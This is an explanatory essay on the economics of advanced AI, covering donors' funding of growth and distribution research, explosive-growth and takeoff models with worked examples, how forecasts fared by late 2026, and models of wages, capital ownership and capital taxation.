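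Safety donors increased their spending on both subjects in 2025 and 2026. GovAI's expenses almost doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million, and Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $8.6 million. Economics was by then one of GovAI's six workstreams. If a sixth of GovAI's spending counts as distributional and, as before, half of Epoch's money counts as growth research, the ratio falls to about 2.2. A single year's ratio is unreliable because grants can cover several years. The $22.7 million that Epoch received in October 2026 could easily raise it again, and the June 2026 call could lower it if enough of its money goes to taxes and labor markets instead of medicine.

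The balance looks very different when the AI companies are included. Together the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic have promised $450 million, about thirteen times what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch for all purposes in 2025 and 2026. The research this money will fund is not yet complete, and much of the money will test remedies such as retraining and income support. Still, funders as a whole no longer neglect AI's effects on workers.

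Theoretical work on distribution under full automation is still hard to fund. If an economist needs $150,000 and a year to work out who would own what in an economy without jobs, the request is too small to interest Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's health staff would want to know which government would use the answer. The Transformative AI Fund makes grants of about that size, but it expects to spend most of its money on preventing catastrophes.

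## How the growth and takeoff models work, and how they have fared

Most of the growth research that safety donors funded rests on one theory of why economies speed up. People have ideas, ideas allow an economy to support more people, and a larger population has more ideas. Davidson and others argue that AI could do what population growth used to do. The theory can be written as one equation, and most of the disagreement is about the values in it and what it leaves out.

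### Ideas, people and machines

Davidson imagines an early society that needs 100 new ideas, such as better ways to farm, to double its population. The small population takes 3,000 years to think of them. With more people, the next 100 ideas take 1,000 years, and the 100 after that take 300.

Ideas are powerful because everyone can use the same one. Besiroglu told the Hear This Idea podcast that giving computers to a hundred people takes a hundred computers, but any number of people can use the chain rule from calculus. Doubling an economy's workers and machines should therefore roughly double its output, and the extra workers' ideas push it above double, which economists call increasing returns.

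The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children even as they grew wealthier, so new ideas raised incomes instead of population. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year. AI could restore the loop if it did research as well as people do. The ideas it produced would lead to better chips, more efficient software and more money for computers, so the world could run more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

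The evidence that ideas drove the long acceleration is suggestive. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who studied five regions that had no contact with one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 120, but five regions is a tiny sample, and the bigger regions may also have had more plants and animals to domesticate. Davidson concedes that most papers on long-run growth favor a different explanation, in which a one-off change around the industrial revolution raised growth. If they are right, there is less reason to expect AI to raise it again.

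Roodman's 2020 model extends the acceleration into the future by fitting a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Davidson reports that the curve reaches infinity by 2047. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so a simple extrapolation puts 30% growth just decades away. But the ancient figures are very uncertain, and growth in the leading economies has not accelerated for more than a century. Davidson gave weight to both Roodman's curve and the recent steady trend, favoring the recent trend for near-term forecasts.

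### The ideas equation

Growth economists often write the theory as

dA/dt = δ · A^φ · R^λ.

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and R is research effort. The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is below 1, percentage growth from a research team of fixed size keeps slowing because ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is lower, they make less than twice as many because some duplicate each other's work.

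Suppose φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and δ = 0.03, and A and R both start at 1. Technology then grows by 3% in the first year. If research effort stays constant, growth falls to 1.6% after 60 years. To keep technology growing at 3%, research effort has to grow by 1.5% a year, because long-run growth equals the growth rate of research effort times λ/(1 − φ), which is 2 here. The theory therefore attributes the steady growth of the past century to the rising number of researchers.

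Now suppose AI does the research, and better technology lets the world run proportionally more AI researchers. R then equals A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.03 · A^1.5. The growth rate is 0.03 · √A, so it rises as technology improves.

| Years from the start | Technology (start = 1) | Annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 33 | 4 | 6% |
| 60 | 100 | 30% |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300% |
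| about 67 | infinite | infinite |

Growth accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1 and stays at 3% if the sum is exactly 1. If λ is 0.4 instead of 1, the sum is 0.9 and growth slows, even though AI systems do all the research.

No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. The equation reaches infinity because it has no term for electricity, land or the months an experiment may take, and one of these would have to limit growth before year 67. The equation can't be used to predict when that would happen. If the limit arrives in year 40, growth will have peaked at about 7.5%, but if it arrives in year 65, the economy will already have had several years of explosive growth.

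The example also assumes that research raises technology more than the evidence cited in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) suggests. It sets λ/(1 − φ) at 2, while the paper cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the United States. At that value, ideas alone would be too weak to cause explosive growth. But an economy with AI workers can also build more workers and machines. Suppose that doubling both raises output directly by a factor of 2^0.9, or 1.87, and that the extra research eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25. Output then rises by a factor of 2.33, while workers and machines only double, so reinvestment can make growth accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the exponent of 0.9 could fall to 0.68 before reinvestment stopped having this effect.

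Software could be a special case, because better software immediately lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Besiroglu and his colleagues estimated the returns to software research using Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured research effort by the number of tests contributors ran on proposed changes, and improvement in play by the computing time it saved. When research effort grew twice as fast, the program improved slightly less than twice as fast. Chess software improving itself would therefore fall just short of an explosion, although a chess program is only a rough guide to AI in general.

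### Davidson's estimate and Jones's doubts

In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at at least 10% by multiplying two probabilities. He thought it more than 30% likely that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% by 2100, and more than one-third likely that such AI would then cause explosive growth. The first probability was more contentious. Cotra had put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at 80%, while an earlier report by Davidson, based on past technologies, had put it at about 20%. Multiplied by the same one-third, these figures would give a 27% and a 7% chance of explosive growth.

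The ideas equation can also produce the much slower growth that he gave at least a 25% chance. If population growth slows and research effort grows by only 0.7% a year, technology in the example grows by 1.4% a year and takes fifty years to double. The equation therefore implies that growth will slow if AI doesn't replace researchers, and may speed up enormously if it does.

Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report and thought 30% growth very unlikely, questioned its argument that growth might rise tenfold again, as it had from 0.3% to 3%. He objected that the ratio depends on the estimate of ancient growth, since the rise was a hundredfold if ancient growth was 0.03% and infinite if it was zero. In his view, history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive to that estimate, but replied that an economist in 1600 could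 have used Jones's reasoning to rule out the 3% growth that later happened.

Jones's more important objection is that bottlenecks can keep extraordinary progress at one task from raising total output much, because spending shifts to whatever is still hard to produce. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine. Farming is now so productive that its share of the American economy has fallen from about half to a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, yet productivity growth has not accelerated. Self-driving cars could replace every driver without getting anyone across town faster. Research has bottlenecks too, since an AI system that needed a bigger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait for someone to build it.

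Davidson answered that people could become far richer without new kinds of infrastructure. Average income was about $10,000 a year, and some people already spent more than $1 million. If AI raised everyone to that level in 18 years, output would grow by about 30% a year. The arithmetic is right, but people who spend that much spend a lot of it on large houses in desirable places and on other people's time, which can't easily be provided to eight billion people. He argued more convincingly that AI could give everyone as much expert medical, legal and business advice as they wanted, and guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. Expert advice is scarce today, so its output could rise a long way before its price collapsed as the price of corn did.

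### How much a bottleneck matters

Erdil and Besiroglu put numbers on this argument. They imagine an economy that depends on many tasks, where AI does some of them in practically unlimited amounts and scarce resources move to the rest. The gain depends on f, the fraction of tasks that AI can't do, and on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This number usually measures how easily machines can replace workers. Here it measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. If it is below 1, the scarce tasks hold back the others, and total output rises by a factor of

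(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If AI can't do 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold, which is 26% a year if spread over twenty years. If AI can't do 25% of tasks and σ is one-third, output rises only eightfold, or 11% a year over the same period. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the eightfold case pessimistic, because estimates of σ between machines and workers in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87. But they allow that people might keep a quarter of tasks if AI proved so unreliable that a human had to supervise important decisions.

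The formula also assumes that there are enough computers to supply all this AI labor. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's chips could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of human workers in the United States. They calculated that if an AI worker cost $15,000 to build, an economy could grow by 30% a year without any new ideas by investing about a fifth of its income in machines and more AI workers. The cost depends on how much computation the human brain does. If the true figure is ten times their best guess, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Falling chip prices would make that growth rate easier to reach.

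They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would be tempted to break any agreement that kept them poorer and militarily weaker. They cite Britain, which tried and failed from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and textile machines from leaving. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about the rules Jones had in mind, which protect established businesses and workers at home. Such rules don't need international agreement, and voters may like them.

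Physical limits might end explosive growth without preventing it from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that people could build on about a hundred times as much land as they have so far. An economy that used land no more efficiently than today's could therefore grow about a hundredfold. At 30% a year, that would take less than 18 years and would still be the fastest growth in history.

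Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warned readers not to place much confidence in that number. The obstacles are related because a low σ makes unreliable AI, slow robotics and protected professions all more damaging, so multiplying the separate chances of overcoming each one would give a misleading answer.

### From training runs to takeoff

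In 2023 Davidson turned from whether growth could explode to how long the transition might take. His takeoff model starts with an estimate of how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, the computing power a dollar buys, and spending on the largest training run. If software efficiency doubles in a year and the other two each rise by 25%, effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 3.1. At that rate, covering a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years, as Davidson found in his simplest version of the model.

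He then simulated investment in more detail, including some bottlenecks, and the time increased to about 12 years. Next he let AI help improve software and chips and raise output, which provided more money for training. This feedback cut the time to five years. Finally he ran the model many times with different inputs, which lowered the median to about three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. In the middle 80% of runs, takeoff lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the result to skiing down Mount Everest, since a continuous descent can still be dangerously fast.

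The model estimates dates and growth rates as well as takeoff speed. Its median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gave with the same assumptions about training. Davidson listed factors he had omitted, including shortages of training data and delays in putting new AI systems to work, both of which would slow takeoff. He also assumed that AI would advance through larger and more efficient versions of existing methods, so a new method that needed much less computing power could make takeoff faster.

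### An economy run by a planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole world economy that anyone can run online. The user chooses inputs such as how much computing power full automation needs, how productive research is, and how easily AI can make up for scarce human work. In the model, investment in chips and research produces effective compute. The share used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the share left to run it determines how many "digital workers" do them. People, AI and other machines produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI, and the cycle repeats. The model projects output, consumption, investment and automation over time.

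In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize consumption over time. The planner invests far more than real investors do. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about half of what the world's workers earn in a year. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that the five largest cloud-computing companies spent about $380 billion on buildings and equipment that year, and gives an estimate of $755 billion for 2026.

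Epoch AI took the gap as a sign that the world may be investing far too little. Real investors may instead be holding back because, unlike the planner, they can't be sure that more computing power will automate more work, and they may lose most of the benefit to competitors or customers. The model has optional settings for uncertainty and for benefits that investors can't capture, and both reduce investment. It still leaves out possible shortages of training data, and it has no interest rates, so nobody can check its predictions against the bond market.

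The default scenario is unusually easy to test because it had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, as the economics podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out. Companies have invested far less than the scenario required, so growth that fast next year is extremely unlikely. A miss would discredit the scenario as a forecast but reveal little about what would happen if AI could do most work.

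### AI that improves AI

Recent models focus on the feedback loop within AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considered what happens once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI. They thought that if better software then set off an intelligence explosion, there was a 60% chance it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, without needing more chips.

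*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connected that loop to the rest of the economy. Better software speeds up research on chips, better chips speed up research on software, and higher output pays for more of both. Growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

In the model from *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same four economists (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues), long-run growth doubles if AI does 8% of the tasks in every part of the economy and becomes explosive at 13%. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much toward that threshold as automating a task in ordinary production, because diminishing returns have been less severe in chip research. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of other work, output becomes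 infinite within six years.

These results depend on an elasticity of substitution of 1, which removes the bottlenecks that worried Jones. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the possible gain grows without limit as σ approaches 1, however many tasks AI can't do. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and discuss the reply by Charles Jones and Tonetti, in which growth trails off because each additional AI worker adds less while people still do the scarce tasks. Davidson and colleagues answer that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but they note that just above the threshold an explosion could take many decades. The 13% figure is therefore best read as a minimum under favorable assumptions, and reaching it would not by itself show that an explosion had begun.

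### The record by December 2026

The early forecasts of AI's abilities now look too cautious. In 2022 Paul Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, and has since proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Cotra's 2020 median forecast for transformative AI was 2050. It is too early to call that forecast wrong, especially since she defined transformative AI by economic growth, but few people who shared it would have expected AI to prove such theorems in 2026.

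Other forecasters did worse. In the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant compares Cotra's forecast of billion-dollar training runs by 2025 with a 2022 forecast by superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

Cotra may nevertheless have been right about the direction, but partly for the wrong reason. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than additional computing power. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At the price Erdil and Besiroglu used in 2023, that many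 operations cost about $50 million, and even at several times that price they would cost much less than $1 billion. Other companies may have spent more, but capabilities arrived early without requiring the spending that Cotra expected.

Davidson's model can accommodate this, because effective compute includes software. But his estimate of software progress may have been too low. He assumed a doubling about every year, while Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated a sixfold annual gain. Software alone would close a 10,000-fold gap in about 13 years at Davidson's rate and five at theirs. People who tracked only the number of chips would have missed much of this progress. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips could also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

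Evidence for the feedback loop itself is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The 13% threshold in the 2026 model applies to all tasks in every part of the economy, while changing code is only one part of research, so the remaining 12% is not directly comparable to it. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. These statements are hard to reconcile, and outsiders don't have the data to determine which is more accurate.

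AI has barely raised output so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Explosive growth would add 30% in a single year. The gain so far also comes mostly from spending on AI rather than from AI doing people's work, and Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Official statistics may miss some of the gain. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that they have understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, but correcting this would still leave growth far below the explosive rate.

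Weak growth in 2026 doesn't refute Davidson, who expected explosive growth only after AI could replace people in most jobs. It does count against the assumption that impressive capabilities would quickly show up in GDP. Many economists think they won't, even in the long run. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that, if AI advances extremely rapidly by 2030, the experts expected American growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

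Forecasts of when AI will arrive have therefore improved faster than forecasts of its economic effects. Better compute data can help predict when an AI system will do most office work, but not whether growth will then be 3.5% or 30%. That depends on bottlenecks and on how people and governments respond to them.

### Looking for decisions that changed

Grants that one of these forecasts demonstrably changed are difficult to find, and neither Davidson nor Berger and Oehlsen named one. The best available account comes from a participant in the discussion of Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, who defended its staff against the charge that their plans assumed AI would arrive later than was likely. This person recalled that grantmakers cared a great deal about how a project would perform if AI arrived within 30 years or was more than 10% likely to end in ruin, and that they spent most of the AI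 safety money on those cases because they thought they could do more good in them. The participant was unsure how to measure this. If the account is right, staff already planned for dates well before Cotra's median, so changing the median from 2050 to 2043 would have redirected few grants.

Publication dates don't settle the question either, because staff could have used a model long before outsiders saw it. An engineer who worked on the takeoff model recalled in the same discussion that Davidson had its basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, more than a year before he published his report. Another participant said Open Philanthropy's advisers had made unusually large returns by betting on faster AI progress than markets expected. If that is true, forecasts had a clearer effect on the advisers' private investments than on any grant the public can identify.

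The forecasts' influence on other researchers is easier to trace. Epoch AI based part of GATE on Cotra's approach, and economists now publish models of explosive growth through the National Bureau of Economic Research. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging economists and policymakers to act now to understand the economics of transformative AI. Davidson and his three co-authors were among the first to sign.

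Beyond requests to policymakers, it is even harder to find a law or public budget that changed because of a growth forecast. The closest thing to a documented plan is Coefficient Giving's June 2026 call for work on global health and poverty, which included explosive growth among the futures applicants might prepare for. But staff could have taken the idea from many places by then, and they were asking how to share the gains, which Davidson's first report had mostly left aside.

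## What the same models say about wages and ownership

Any growth model that includes both workers and machines also implies what each earns, so donors who paid for research on growth might have got research on distribution at no extra cost. Korinek and Suh (2024) note in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that Davidson's takeoff model "does not focus on the wage implications", but other growth economists did look at wages, including Trammell and Korinek in their 2020 survey, *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*. This defense of the donors is fairly good for average wages but weak for ownership, which most of these models leave out.

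### Output, wages and the labor share

Suppose an economy produces output Y from capital K and labor L according to the formula

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The number a sets how much capital matters at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now applies to machines and workers. Below 1 they are gross complements, and above 1 gross substitutes. If employers compete for workers, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is

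w = (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1/σ).

Suppose a is 0.4 and the economy starts with one unit each of capital and labor. Workers receive 60% of income. Suppose capital then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same.

| | Start (K = 1) | Complements (σ = 0.5, K = 100) | Substitutes (σ = 2, K = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 1.7 | 21.2 |
| Average wage | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Labor share | 60% | 99% | 13% |
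| Total income from capital | 0.4 | 0.01 | 18.4 |

When machines and workers are complements, extra machines are of little use without more people to run them. A hundredfold increase in machines raises output 1.7-fold and wages 2.7-fold, while the owners' income from machines falls 97%. When machines and workers are substitutes, the same increase raises output 21-fold and wages 4.6-fold. Labor's share of income drops to 13%, but workers still earn more than in the first case, where they receive nearly all the income.

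The evidence suggests that capital and labor are complements in today's economy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. But those studies measured past technology, and AI could raise σ.

Wages rise in both cases. An economist who uses this formula to forecast wages rules out a decline from the start, because in the formula adding machines always makes workers more productive.

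### When wages fall

Wages can fall when machines take over work that people used to do. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy wages are highest at a particular labor share, which depends only on capital per worker. Automation lowers the labor share, so it raises wages while the share is above that level and reduces them once the share is below it.

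Suppose output is L^s × K^(1−s), where s is the labor share, and each worker has ten units of capital. The wage is then s × 10^(1−s). If automation lowers the labor share from 60% to 43%, the wage rises by 6%. If the share then falls to 20%, the wage falls by 21%, although output increases throughout. Autor and Kausik conclude that a declining labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. Their conclusion is reassuring about moderate automation, but it doesn't extend to a labor share near zero.

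Wages also fall if machines replace workers one for one while some other input stays scarce. Suppose output is

Y = (K + L)^0.9 × M^0.1,

where M is a fixed amount of land or minerals. Start with one unit of each input and again let capital grow a hundredfold. Output rises 34-fold, but the wage falls by 32%. Each new machine does a worker's job, and all the workers and machines have to share the same land. The landowners always receive a tenth of output, so their income rises 34-fold too. If land were not scarce, the wage would stay where it was.

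Korinek and Suh give land and minerals the same 10% weight in one version of their model. Their main version leaves out scarce land and models a race between automation and the supply of machines. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. People can do any task, while machines can do only those below a line that rises as computing improves. As long as the tasks above the line can occupy everyone, workers are scarce and earn more than machines. If the line rises too fast, some people have to go back to tasks that machines can do, and everyone's pay drops to what a machine earns.

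Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. In "business as usual", output grows by about 2% a year and wages nearly keep up. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks, but many harder ones remain. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

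The starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.40, which falls 64% to 0.50. Meanwhile, output in the model grows at the fastest sustained rate in history.

In a version of their model with scarce land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If AI also automates research, the feedback that makes growth explosive could also improve technology enough to raise wages without limit. A government could instead slow automation to keep wages growing, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

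*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a revised survey published in an economics journal in 2026, also reaches a mixed conclusion. It finds that full automation of production reliably raises growth and lowers the labor share, but that wages, which matter most to workers, may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources, and whether new technology favors labor or capital.

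Having a job also does not guarantee workers a large share of income. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates work that is essential to growth from work that is not. In its model, computers eventually do all the essential work, while people may keep some of the rest. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing power has more important uses. In the model, a worker's wage approaches the value, in other uses, of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a million chips could do all human work, then once the economy runs a billion chips, labor receives about 0.1% of income, even if everyone is employed.

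Economists can also derive wage forecasts directly from forecasts of AI's abilities. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) turns assumptions about how much cognitive work AI can do into projections of output, wages, the labor share and unemployment from 2026 to 2030. Displaced workers in its model have to search for jobs in other occupations, which makes it more useful to a labor ministry than a model in which everyone changes jobs instantly.

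### Gains and losses among workers

An average wage can rise while many people's pay falls. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) classify workers by their relation to AI instead of by education. Some do work that AI can do, such as translation, customer service and routine coding. Others, such as engineers and researchers, help build AI but could also work elsewhere. The rest, including doctors and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

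A translator's pay equals the price of the AI that could do the same work, so it falls as AI improves. An engineer's pay rises faster than output because AI companies and other employers compete for the same people. A doctor's pay rises in line with output.

The size of these effects follows from the model's equations. In one example, translators, engineers and doctors are groups of equal size who start on the same pay, and translators and engineers contribute equally to making AI. By the time AI has replaced translators everywhere outside the AI industry, output has risen by only 10%. Engineers earn 65% more, doctors 10% more and translators 45% less. From then on, all the translators work on building AI, and their pay grows with output again. If they could not do that work, their pay would keep falling.

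Retraining translators as engineers helps those who switch but doesn't narrow the wage gap between the two groups, because the AI industry expands until the ratio of engineers' to translators' pay is back where it was. Taxing engineers to compensate translators can leave both groups better off. The tax rate needed to keep translators at their old pay rises at first and may later fall. The rate needed to hold the ratio between the two groups' incomes constant keeps rising.

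If one company controls AI, it charges more and AI spreads more slowly. Translators lose less, but there are smaller gains to share. In the early years, a tax on the company's profits would not raise enough to compensate translators. Without a monopoly, all income in the model is wages, so there are no owners of capital to tax.

### Who owns the machines

As the labor share falls, a household's income depends more on what it owns. Let the richest tenth of people earn 30% of wages and own 70% of capital. If the labor share is s, their share of total income is

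0.3s + 0.7(1 − s).

In the economy where machines and workers are substitutes, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 13%, and the richest tenth's share rises from 46% to 65%. The richest tenth's total income rises 30-fold and everyone else's rises 14-fold, but a worker who owns no capital sees only a 4.6-fold rise. If everyone owns the same amount of capital instead, the richest tenth's share of income falls from 22% to 13%.

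Output, wages and the labor share are identical in the two cases, so a forecast of all three doesn't show whether capital is widely owned or held mostly by a few rich families. In the model, ownership matters more when capital earns more. If machines and workers are complements, capital earns so little that the richest tenth's share falls from 46% to 30%, even with the same concentrated ownership.

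Korinek and Suh avoid the issue of distribution by assuming a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. This simplification is common in growth theory and reasonable for studying output, but it means that nobody in the model can become poor by losing a job. When wages collapse, the household receives as capital income what it used to earn in wages.

### Unequal saving and returns

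Trammell and Patel focus on ownership, starting from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless something like a war interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because, while machines needed workers, the capital that rich families accumulated lowered returns and raised wages. They expect this check on inequality to disappear once machines can make everything people want, or close substitutes for it. People might still work, and could even earn very high wages, but their labor would no longer limit production.

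Ownership in the United States is already concentrated. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, the country scores 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock held by households, and the poorest half own 1%.

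If every kind of capital became equally valuable, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 100%. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect an even higher figure than 0.75 for the United States, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing. An ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips or robots, and billionaires are unlikely to bid for it.

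Inequality would then keep growing if some people persistently saved more than others. Suppose one family has ten times the capital of another, and both earn a 10% return. The richer family reinvests 80% of its income and the poorer family 40%, so their fortunes grow by 8% and 4% a year. After fifty years the gap has widened from 10 to 1 to 66 to 1. If automation raises the return to 50% and both families keep saving at the same rates, their fortunes grow by 40% and 20% a year, and the gap after fifty years exceeds 22,000 to 1. Faster growth would make existing differences in saving matter far more, which is a reason for anyone studying inequality to care about growth forecasts.

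Returns may differ as well, since small investors can't easily buy into the private companies where much of the growth happens. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, though that still leaves four-fifths in public companies. In 2026 Trammell told Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that he expected access to improve in the long run, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. Public offerings would let small investors buy shares, but they wouldn't help the quarter of Americans who have no wealth to invest.

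Trammell and Patel also expect inheritance to matter more. Young people now catch up with their elders by saving from their wages, which they could not do if wages became a negligible part of income.

For a similar reason, poor countries would lose their means of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich countries on average, because imported machines and methods make underused workers much more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, countries' relative incomes would roughly follow the capital they started with. Natural resources would not help much, because they bring in only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

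Trammell advises such countries to invest in the AI economy early, through national funds or subsidies that help citizens buy shares. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks that freely available AI models might instead let some of them leap ahead, as Nigeria did in mobile banking. He also thinks economists studying AI have neglected middle-income countries more than any other subject.

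### Whether capital could take everything

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the capital share but not that the labor share must approach zero. He explains that this would happen only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if people kept adding capital forever. They will keep adding it only while a new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and savers want another 3%, a new chip has to earn 33% a year.

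His point matters a great deal in the economy where machines and workers are substitutes. If a unit of capital costs one unit of output, its yearly return starts at 40%, falls to 18% when capital has grown a hundredfold, and never drops below 16%. Investors who need a 33% return stop adding capital once it has doubled, and the labor share settles at 52%. Investors who need 10% never stop, and the labor share approaches zero. Both outcomes occur with the same σ, so the labor share depends as much on how fast machines lose value as on how well they replace people.

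Albrecht is right that the capital share can rise without reaching 100%. This weakens the prediction that a few families will end up with nearly everything, but it does less to weaken the case for studying ownership. He thinks a capital share of 70% or 80% is possible. At 75%, the richest tenth in the earlier example would receive 60% of all income.

### Taxing capital

To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital. If only one country taxed capital, investors would build their next machines elsewhere. At a 5% return, it would take a decade or more for this to leave twice as much capital in the low-tax country, but at a 100% return it would take only a year. A tax haven might then outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Governments could tax land and other natural resources, which can't move, but such a tax can't raise more than the resources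 earn.

Albrecht objects that workers would pay the tax even if every country joined in, because investors can respond by saving less. In the same example, suppose investors insist on a 20% return after tax. Without a tax, they accumulate 36 units of capital and the wage is 1.8. If the government takes a fifth of capital income, machines have to earn 25% before tax, so investors hold only about 7 units and the wage falls to 1.0. The tax raises 0.36, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of it.

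This result depends on investors refusing to accept even a slightly lower return, and capital would take time to shrink. Trammell and Patel worry about people who save almost regardless of the return, for influence or for the sake of accumulating, and who might keep investing after a tax. Whether the tax helps workers therefore depends on how the very rich respond to it, which a production function can't show. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth. In January 2026 they added that a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, would avoid slowing growth, but that ownership could still become completely concentrated.

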